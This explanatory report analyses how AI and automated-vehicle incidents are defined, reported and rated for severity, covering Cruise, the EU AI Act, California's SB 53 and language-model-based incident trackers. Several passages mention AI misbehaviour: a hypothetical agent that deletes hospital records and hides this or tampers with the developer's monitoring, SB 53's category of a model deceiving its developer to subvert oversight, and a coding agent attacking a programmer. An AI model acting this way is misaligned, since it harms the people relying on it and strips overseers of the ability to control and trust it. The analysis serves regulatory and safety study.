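- The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024).
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. It had also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.
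- In November 2024 Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the terms.

In the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Ten months earlier, Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials.

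Quinn Emanuel collected and reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. Its clients were Cruise and GM, so it lacked financial independence in the sense NASA uses for software checkers. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's. The lack of financial independence does not show that the firm's finding on intent was biased, since prosecutors had powers and evidence that it lacked, and a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial. Much of what the public knows about the omissions also comes from the firm's report.

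The longer deadline that NHTSA introduced in 2025 would probably not have prevented the omission, because Cruise's managers knew about the dragging before the company filed its one-day report. A similar omission could now last longer, because companies no longer have to review and update a report by the tenth day, although they must still correct any error they discover.

### Tracking severity over time

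The published reports are a poor measure of whether crashes involving automated vehicles are becoming more or less severe. Suppose a robotaxi company has 100 crashes a year, and ten of them send someone to hospital. If the $1,000 threshold removes 30 minor crashes from the data, the share of reported crashes that send someone to hospital rises from 10% to 14%, even though the crashes themselves have not changed. The threshold does not affect counts of deaths or air bag deployments, so using those counts would avoid this problem.

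Even those counts are hard to interpret, because companies do not have to give NHTSA their fleet size or mileage. A company with twice as many air bag deployments as another may have driven ten times as far. Counts for Level 2 systems also depend on how manufacturers learn of crashes. Some receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others rely on customers to complain, so a manufacturer that monitors its cars better can look more dangerous.

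California collects mileage from companies that test automated vehicles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's mandatory collision reports with a database built from news coverage. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most four incidents a month, while the state had up to 22. When each source was used to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion", the results matched for only 15.3% of months (kappa = 0.062). The number of incidents per million miles appeared to fall between late 2020 and late 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. The analysis counts every incident equally, whether it involved a dented bumper or a death, although other researchers have applied severity weights to news-based AI incident data.

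California's collision reports may also omit some of the worst crashes. Cruise concluded that it did not have to file a report for its 2 October crash because it understood the requirement to apply only to cars with a testing permit, and its taxi had a deployment permit. If Cruise was right, the mandatory record that Abraham and colleagues use as their benchmark did not have to include the most severe crash in the company's history.

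## Which AI incidents the law makes reportable

Cruise itself decided that California's collision rules did not cover the worst crash in its history. AI laws similarly let the company that built a system usually decide first whether an event meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. If the company decides it does not, the authorities may never hear of the event.

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September.

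The EU and California both set a threshold for reporting instead of using a graded scale, but the EU's threshold is much lower. An AI error that puts one person in hospital can be serious enough to report in the EU, while a developer in California might not have to report $900 million of damage caused by its model if nobody was hurt.

### Incidents, hazards and disasters

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, wants countries to use compatible terms for AI failures. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, separate events that caused harm from events that could have done so, and grade both groups:

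| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | An event that could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a violation of human rights or of laws protecting certain other rights |
| Serious AI incident | A death, or a serious form of one of those harms; a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible |
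| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope |

The OECD counts near misses as hazards and leaves each country to decide where ordinary harm ends and serious harm begins. It allows for harm that builds up, since a "series of events" can be an incident and several small incidents can amount to a serious one. Its definition also covers harm from "one or more AI systems", including agents that interact with each other.

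### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes only the serious incidents reportable, and its definition closely resembles the OECD's. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is a "serious incident" if it directly or indirectly leads to:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights; or
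- serious harm to property or the environment.

An incident is reportable only if the harm has happened, so near misses do not count. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must report it. This duty applies to "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and those built into products such as machinery.

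The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how the Commission would interpret each item. Its list of serious harms to health resembles the one drug regulators use but adds to it. The list includes temporary impairment of a body function and any psychological illness that interferes with daily life, so the threshold is lower than the word "serious" suggests.

Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose. The cost of the damage should also exceed 5% of the purchase price, though cost is not the deciding factor. Damage of just over €1,000 could therefore qualify if it made a €20,000 machine unusable.

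Read literally, the item on fundamental rights would cover any breach of many laws, because it lacks the word "serious". The Commission narrows it to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as when a recruitment system excludes candidates by ethnicity.

The draft also treats an AI system as a cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in the same form without it. The cause can be indirect. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result, the patient's injury still counts. Harm does not count if it came from a user error that the provider could not have expected.

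Under the AI Act, providers of AI medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already cover injuries.

### Deadlines and the provider's own investigation

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* reproduces the reporting rules for high-risk systems. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, suspicion is enough. The table gives the outer limits, alongside those in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

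| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most capable general-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that also breaks EU law and harms shared interests in several countries | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
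| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

Under Article 73, the reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, in some cases, when the organisation using the system does. A hospital that takes a week to tell the provider may therefore use up half the reporting period. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

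The provider then investigates its own system, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule protects evidence much as securing the wreckage does after an aviation accident, but the provider keeps custody of the evidence.

The national authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. These can include withdrawing or banning the system, according to Mondaq's summary of a guide from Spain's AI supervisor. Few providers will have finished investigating by then, so the authority may have to act on the company's first account. Article 73 does not require an independent check of that account.

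### What the 2026 amendments postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance.

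Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026 because it is not in the postponed part of the Act. But legislators did postpone nearly all the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk systems, and so no incidents to report, until December 2027. An authority could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 73 too if they had wanted that result.

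Final guidelines might have settled the point. The Act required the Commission to issue them by 2 August 2025, but according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the draft came out on 26 September, with comments open until 7 November. The Commission finished its transparency guidelines in July 2026 but appears not to have issued a final version of the incident guidelines by October.

### The separate duty for the most capable models

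Companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the EU's term for the most capable models, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Under *Article 113* of the amended Act, this duty has applied since August 2025. The Omnibus did not delay it, so it is the more immediate obligation for a company such as OpenAI.

The Act does not set a deadline in days for these reports. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show how they will comply. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies must also send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

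The five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches brings the Code closer to covering potential harm, because someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, may not use them to hurt anyone for months, if ever. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

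### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law, SB 53, covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The statute, as published by CounselStack, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
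2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or commit an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

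The first three kinds of incident are reportable only if harm has already happened. If a foreign government steals a model's weights and the developer discovers it the same day, the theft alone is not reportable, although a warning would be most useful then. Near misses are reportable only under the fourth kind, and only if they involve deception.

The definition that applies to whistleblowers, in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, also covers a theft of model weights that leads to property damage. An employee can therefore get legal protection for raising a theft that the employer has no duty to report. Some commentary on SB 53 quotes the whistleblower definition as if it were the reporting test, which makes the reporting duty look broader than it is.

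There is a good reason for the evaluation exclusion. Developers tempt models to deceive them to find out whether they will, and might test less if they had to report every time a model deceived them. The exclusion is also fairly narrow. It does not apply to the other three kinds of incident, so an injury during a test would still count. It covers only tests designed to bring out deception, so a developer could not rely on it if a model disabled its monitoring during an ordinary coding test. But the developer designed the test and is usually the only one who knows what it was for.

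### Who decides and who checks

A California developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the reporting rules that CounselStack reproduces. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. The state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but does not have to. After the Cruise crash, federal rules did require the company to correct errors it discovered, but it still left out the dragging for a month.

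| | EU, high-risk systems | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who first decides that an event is reportable? | The provider | The developer |
| Do near misses count? | No | Only certain kinds of deception by a model |
| Who receives the report? | A national market surveillance authority | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Can the authority reclassify the event? | Article 73 has no procedure for it | The reporting rules have no procedure for it |
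| Must anyone independent investigate? | No | No |

Either authority can still disagree with the company. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, so a dispute over an unreported event could end with the Attorney General seeking a fine. Correcting a classification this way is slow and depends on somebody finding out about the event.

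In California, members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers. The state must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests, so the public will learn little from them. From January 2027, the state will publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it too relies on the developer to recognise the incident. Illinois's SB 315 uses audits. Auditors may notice that a company has no working procedure for identifying incidents, but unlike accident investigators, they are not normally called in because something has gone wrong, and they may never look at the event that matters.

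### A hospital loses its appointments

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to tidy its booking system. The agent mistakes the table of future appointments for duplicates and deletes it. Staff spend two weeks phoning patients, but nobody is injured.

In the EU, the provider has to report under Article 73 only if the agent is high-risk. If the agent only books appointments, it probably is not high-risk, but it could be if it also decides which patients are eligible for treatment. If the agent runs on one of the most capable general-purpose models, the company behind the model may have a separate duty to report the event to the AI Office once it learns of it.

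Assuming that the agent is high-risk, the provider then has to find a harm on the list:

- *Health.* Nobody was hurt. This could change, because the harm can be indirect and a missed scan may matter months later.
- *Critical infrastructure.* A hospital provides an essential service, and the draft guidance counts a disruption of social and economic activities as serious. It also gives lost patient data as an example of irreversible disruption, if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct the data.
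- *Fundamental rights.* Losing personal data can breach data protection law, but one hospital's appointments are probably not the large-scale interference that the Commission has in mind.
- *Property.* The guidance tests damage against a purchase price, and an appointment has none.

The case therefore depends mostly on whether the hospital had a backup. If it did, the event is a near miss and the provider does not have to report it. If it did not, and staff cannot rebuild the list from letters and emails, the provider has two days to report it. If nobody knows by then whether the list can be recovered, the provider should send an initial report.

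In California, the incident is not reportable with or without the backup, because nobody stole any weights, the damage is far below $1 billion, and nobody was injured. The table shows how the facts change whether an incident is reportable, assuming the agent is high-risk under EU law and runs on a frontier model under California law.

| What happened next | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital restored the records | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
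| Nobody could restore or rebuild the records | Probably reportable within 2 days | Not reportable |
| A patient missed an appointment and died as a result | Reportable within 10 days | Reportable if the deletion counts as a loss of control |
| The agent hid the deletion from the hospital, which restored the records | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| The agent tampered with the developer's monitoring to hide the deletion, and the hospital restored the records | Probably not reportable | Reportable if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

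California's fourth category covers deception only when it is against the developer, so an agent that lies to the hospital falls outside it. Europe's test covers deception only if it leads to a listed harm. The provider could leave the lie unreported under both laws, even though a safety researcher would probably consider it the most worrying part of the case.

### When several systems cause the harm

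Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the EU's draft guidance has another gap because it assumes one AI system and one event. They say some of the worst harm may come from systems reacting to each other or from many small steps. They cite pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market that raised prices by responding to one another, although no company had told them to collude. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed, the attackers divided the work into innocent-looking tasks, none of which would clearly be an incident by itself.

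The draft's test of causation works for some of these cases. If one company's agent wrongly labels the hospital's appointment records as duplicates and another company's agent deletes everything with that label, both agents are causes, because the records would have survived if either agent had been absent. Both providers would therefore have to report.

The test works less well when either agent alone would have caused the harm. If two cleaning agents are both about to delete the table, removing the one that acted first changes almost nothing. Its provider could argue that the records would have been deleted anyway. An authority might answer that the harm "in its concrete form", as the draft puts it, includes which agent deleted the records and when. When hundreds of agents trade or bid against each other, it may be impossible to tell which ones affected the outcome.

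Copying the OECD's "one or more AI systems" and "series of events" into the guidance would remove doubt about whether such cases can count. Not all the examples would qualify, because the harm must still be on the EU's list. Higher fuel prices are hard to fit under any of the list's four items. Fernández Ashman and colleagues also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading briefly wiped nearly a trillion dollars off the value of shares. Prices recovered most of the loss the same day, so a provider could argue the disruption was not irreversible.

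They also complain that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report. This matters most when an incident involves several companies' agents, since each company may see only its own agent behaving normally.

### When other governments need to know

A national authority that receives a report may also need to warn other countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when. An assessor works through them in order:

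1. Was AI a cause?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. Did the AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take a model's weights, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough to escalate at once, even if nobody has been hurt.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor rates them together.
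5. Is there harm of a recognised type, and does it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The three possible outcomes are "escalate" (countries need to coordinate a response), "alert" (they should share information or offer help), and "discard" (no international response is needed). The third criterion borrows from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox.

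Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten documented cases:

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people without consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
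| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| Researchers opened an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, an agent platform, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
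| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

A near-miss rule also counts harm that could have happened. In the Moltbook case, the actual harm rated only 2 or 3, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had misused the tokens. The deleted appointments would probably prompt an alert for the same reason if other hospitals used the same agent.

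The exercise is better evidence of where such rules are hard to apply than of whether these particular rules give the right answers. The same people designed the criteria and rated the cases, and no outside panel had decided beforehand which cases deserved an international response. Gomez and colleagues report no kappa (a measure of agreement between raters), although they accept that other assessors might judge the cases differently.

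According to the paper, the Grok images and the psychological harm escalated because their combined harm was severe enough. But it also reports that neither case reached level 4 on the severity scale in any category of harm, that both scored 3 in several, and that the scale has no way of combining categories. It is therefore unclear how either case could have passed the fifth criterion on the published scale. The assessors may have been right that the harm was severe, but they seem to have reached that conclusion partly without the scale.

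Existing laws rate events one at a time, so they have more trouble with harm that adds up across many small events. One fake image may seem minor compared with a death, but millions of them do great damage. The Code of Practice lets a company report similar incidents together, which saves paperwork, but the group still counts as no more serious than its worst incident. The EU's rules for digital failures in finance require banks to assess related failures together, and they use moderate thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a loss of €100,000. By comparison, Gomez and colleagues note that a breach causing psychological harm to some of 10,000 users would fall well short of California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

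Some harm has no starting point from which to count a fifteen-day deadline. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure does not show that the chatbot caused these signs, and many of these people would have been ill anyway. The company would have to report constantly if every such week counted as an incident, and the authorities would receive no reports of this harm if none did.

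Gomez and colleagues suggest treating user distress as banks treat fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and raises the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI company would likewise report when the share of users in distress rose sharply or stayed above its usual level. This requires companies to measure the same thing, which they do not yet do. OpenAI counts signs of mental illness, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations could undermine a user's ability to think and act independently. Each company will in effect decide what level counts as normal until somebody else does.

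## How AI incident databases rate severity with language models

Governments publish few of the AI incident reports they receive, so researchers mostly rely on news stories to judge how severe AI incidents are. There are too many stories for a small staff to grade by hand, so two public trackers, one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one at the OECD, use language models to rate severity.

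### From a news story to a rating

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts news stories from the public. For example, someone who thinks the flight-control software makes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes an AI incident can submit a story about them. Staff review the submission and attach it to an incident record with other reports of the same event. They also search for new incidents themselves.

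The database counts one harmful event or continuous episode as a single incident, and includes later lawsuits or fines in the same record. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) follows this rule when it combines records from the AIID and two other collections, and uses a language model to decide which ones describe the same incident. The model has instructions to keep records separate when a match is uncertain, because wrongly merging two incidents removes one from the data, which is worse than leaving a duplicate.

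The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the AIID's incidents with a language-model pipeline that Arcola AI built and runs. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version. One of Anthropic's Claude models read all the reports on an incident, summarised them and listed the harms. In a separate step, the model received only that structured list and rated the severity of each harm. Mylius kept the reports out of the second step because the commentary in them had contributed to wrong ratings, but this means the second step cannot correct an omission in the first.

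The tool also stores a confidence estimate for every rating, along with a short justification that readers can consult if they doubt the rating.

### Ten types of harm and five levels

The types of harm come from a framework by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) count a harm as AI harm only if it is directly linked to the AI's behaviour and would not have occurred without it. For example, they exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi because staff had failed to apply the brakes after a maintenance check.

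The framework separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm, from intangible harm, such as discrimination. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say it harmed the referee or the fans.

Hoffmann and Frase also separate harm that occurred from harm that could have occurred, but they left severity to future work. Mylius added the severity levels. MIT FutureTech, a research group, adapted the scale for a survey of experts and published its version. The table gives shortened criteria from that version for four of the ten types of harm.

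| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a brief local disruption | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Moderate to significant local disruption | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread regional disruption, or failure of a critical service | Identifiable data on up to a million people |
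| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Regional or national collapse | Data on more than a million people |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Continental or global collapse | Total surveillance, or global loss of privacy |

The other six types are property damage, environmental damage, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, violations of human or civil rights, and harm to democratic norms. Property damage uses the same dollar amounts as financial loss. Differential treatment has no numbers. Its level 2 includes "systemic discrimination" and its level 3 includes "institutionalized discrimination", so a rater reading about biased hiring software could reasonably choose either.

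The tracker now also covers psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to tell what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It rates incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harm, such as job losses, that builds up across many events.

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) explains that each type of harm gets three ratings. The direct rating covers harm that the incident itself caused, and the indirect rating covers secondary effects. The inferred rating covers harm that the model concludes from the reports but that the reports do not state. With ten types of harm, each incident gets 30 ratings.

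### Rating the 737 MAX crashes

Giudici and colleagues print a few rows of the tracker's data as it stood in June 2026. One record, dated 2018, lists airline passengers and crew as the people harmed. It does not name the aircraft, but the details fit the 737 MAX crashes. The tracker gives it a 4 for direct physical harm, a 1 for direct harm from malicious content and a 1 for inferred harm to privacy.

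Under the survey version of the scale, the physical rating should be level 4. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Hoffmann and Frase, which is above the limit of 99 deaths for level 3 and far below the million needed for level 5.

Property damage is harder to rate. Two destroyed airliners are level 3 if together they were worth less than $100 million and level 4 if they were worth more, so the rating may depend on whether the rater uses the list price or what the airlines paid. The cost of grounding other aircraft would be an indirect financial loss. A $20 billion loss would have no level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion.

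The 1 for privacy probably means that the crashes did not affect anyone's privacy. But a 1 on this scale can also mean that the harm was small or that nobody reported any. A count of "negligible" ratings therefore combines incidents known to be harmless with incidents for which the articles didn't mention any harm.

The severity level can also change depending on how the database groups events. If two crashes killed 60 people each, separate records would both get a 3 for physical harm, but a single record covering both crashes would get a 4.

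Death totals also depend on which incidents a database includes. Many engineers would not call the 737 MAX's flight-control software AI, and the CSET framework lets its users define AI themselves. Including this record adds 346 to the total number of deaths attributed to AI.

*CSETv0*, an earlier CSET scheme for the AI Incident Database, gave each incident one overall level for harm that was caused "or nearly" caused, so an airliner that almost crashed could rate as high as one that did. A separate field recorded whether the harm had happened. Two human annotators classified each incident, but annotators covered only about a hundred incidents. A language model can rate more than a thousand and rate them all again when somebody adds a new type of harm.

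### How well the model agrees with experts

According to the tracker's website, the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. The source given for this claim is an article listed as forthcoming. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, another of the project's pages, states that a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

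The closest thing to the promised article is a pilot study, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and rated each one independently, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a rating for each incident. The researchers compared eight models' ratings with the agreed ones.

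A weighted kappa measured agreement on severity, giving partial credit for ratings that were close. The penalty for a disagreement is the square of the gap between the two ratings, so ratings of 2 and 3 have a penalty of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 have a penalty of 16.

The two reviewers reached a weighted kappa of 0.31 for severity, in the range usually called "fair". Several models scored at least as high against the consensus, without changes to their instructions. The claim on the website is therefore true of the pilot, but mostly because the experts agreed so little. Hospital managers reached a kappa of about 0.5 on the patient harm scale, even though the kappa in that study gave no credit for near agreement.

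*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) shows how much a model's success depends on the human baseline used to judge it. A language model identified which work tasks each of 286 incidents had affected, and its kappa against two researchers' consensus was 0.76. That fell short of the level the study had set from the researchers' own checks, even though it was much higher than the 0.31 that counted as success for severity. Identifying affected work tasks is different from judging harm, and probably easier.

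The pilot's comparison also favours the models. Suppose the two reviewers agree on 60 of 100 ratings and settle the other 40 by adopting each reviewer's answer half the time. Each reviewer then matches the consensus 80 times. A model that matches it 60 times agrees with the consensus as often as the reviewers agree with each other, but less often than either reviewer does.

The sample is also small. The 100 severity ratings came from only ten incidents, each rated for ten types of harm, so a reviewer who misunderstood one story could get several ratings wrong. If most of the ratings were 1, which is likely when few incidents cause many types of harm, a high level of agreement expected by chance may also have lowered kappa, as it did for the doctors who reviewed prisoners' records.

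The researchers acknowledge these limits and plan a larger study. They changed the instructions only for a different task, assigning incidents to the risk categories of the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight models had done worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and proposed five clarifications. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all the tasks. But the test used the same ten incidents that had prompted the clarifications, so it could not show whether they would help with new ones. The researchers plan to hold back some incidents to test this.

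They also ran each model three times on the same incidents. On average across the tasks, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the human baseline on severity. A model that agrees well with experts overall may therefore give the same incident a different severity level when run again.

In Mylius's earlier, rougher spot checks, the tool's severity rating seemed to be one or two levels away from a human's in about 20% of incidents. Errors were more common where the scale relied on words instead of numbers.

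### What the news leaves out

Even a perfect rater could rate only the incidents that journalists chose to cover. In March 2023, more than 99% of the AIID's reports were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. They also expect the database to contain too many newsworthy harms and too few incidents from before a system's release. Abraham and colleagues add that news coverage misses minor events. A tally of the tracker's ratings will therefore probably make the typical AI incident look worse than it is and miss many incidents reported in other languages.

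The articles also often lack the facts needed to rate severity. In the earlier CSET scheme, annotators could not tell in 44 of 100 cases whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred, and in 16 they could not settle on a severity level. A model given the same articles has no more information than the annotators had, so it has to guess if it is required to choose a number.

Even rare errors can distort the count of the worst incidents. For direct financial harm, the tracker listed 1,166 incidents at level 1 and 10 at level 5 in June 2026. If the model wrongly rated 1% of the level 1 incidents as level 5, that would add about 12 incidents to level 5, more than doubling its count. Errors that large are rarer than errors of one or two levels, but Mylius found some incidents where the tool's rating and a human's were much further apart.

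The source of the reports also affects how much harm a database shows. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of incidents and security flaws involving AI agents for *The Agent Incident Registry*. Among the 336 in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved actual harm. When they excluded records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the share rose to 40%. Many of the records were security researchers' demonstrations, which seldom hurt anyone, so the share depended on how many of those the catalogue included.

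Trends in severity ratings are also unreliable. An older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reported that incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories had almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Harm may have grown that fast, but people were also using AI more and journalists were writing more about it. Such claims can spread quickly. Abraham and colleagues describe an AIID blog post which stated that fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video) had become "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

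### Adding up the levels

Analysts often want to give severe incidents more weight than minor ones. Severity levels only put incidents in order, so averaging them, the simplest method, can hide large differences in harm. For example, two incidents with financial losses at levels 5 and 1 have an average of 3, the same as two incidents at level 3, but losses total at least $100 billion for the first pair and at most $200 million for the second.

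Europe's aviation regulators avoid this problem by publishing a numerical value for each risk score, but the tracker has no such values. Mylius also warns that levels are not comparable across categories, so a 4 for privacy is not necessarily as bad as a 4 for physical harm. Even the weighted kappa in the pilot is calculated as if every step between levels were equal.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) count harms instead of assigning severity levels. They looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged American users to harm themselves or failed to discourage it. A language model found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024, with two harms in total. For 2025 it found twelve incidents and between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve incidents concerned individual people. The others were reports of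 safety tests or broad entries, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users.

Incidents thus rose sixfold while estimated harms rose at least five-thousandfold, and a handful of entries produced nearly all of the increase in harms. Weighting incidents by the number of harms makes larger events count for more, but it also makes the total depend on a few very uncertain estimates. Mengesha and colleagues treat the AIID figures only as a lower limit on harm and want analysts to estimate separately how many people use the systems.

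Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, tried to avoid numerical severity. Their score, AIH, uses only the order of the severity levels and rises as a larger share of a category's incidents is rated near the severe end. Using human annotations from another public collection, the AIAAIC repository, they found that political and physical harms scored highest. However, they note that on ranked data AIH is a linear transformation of an older index, which essentially averages the ranks. AIH therefore still assumes equal steps between levels, because an average of ranks changes by the same amount for every step.

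Giudici and colleagues applied AIH to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. For direct harm, toxic or malicious content ranked first at 0.36 and environmental damage last at 0.25. They then combined the direct, indirect and inferred ratings using a second measure, based on the Gini index that economists use for income inequality. This nearly reversed the order, with environmental damage first at 0.461 and malicious content last at 0.359.

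The second measure depends on how unevenly incidents are spread across the five levels, regardless of which level has the most. If every incident in a category were at the same level, the formula would give about 0.462, whether that level was negligible or catastrophic. Environmental damage comes very close to this value because almost every incident did negligible damage to the environment. According to an older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident had scored above 1 for direct environmental damage.

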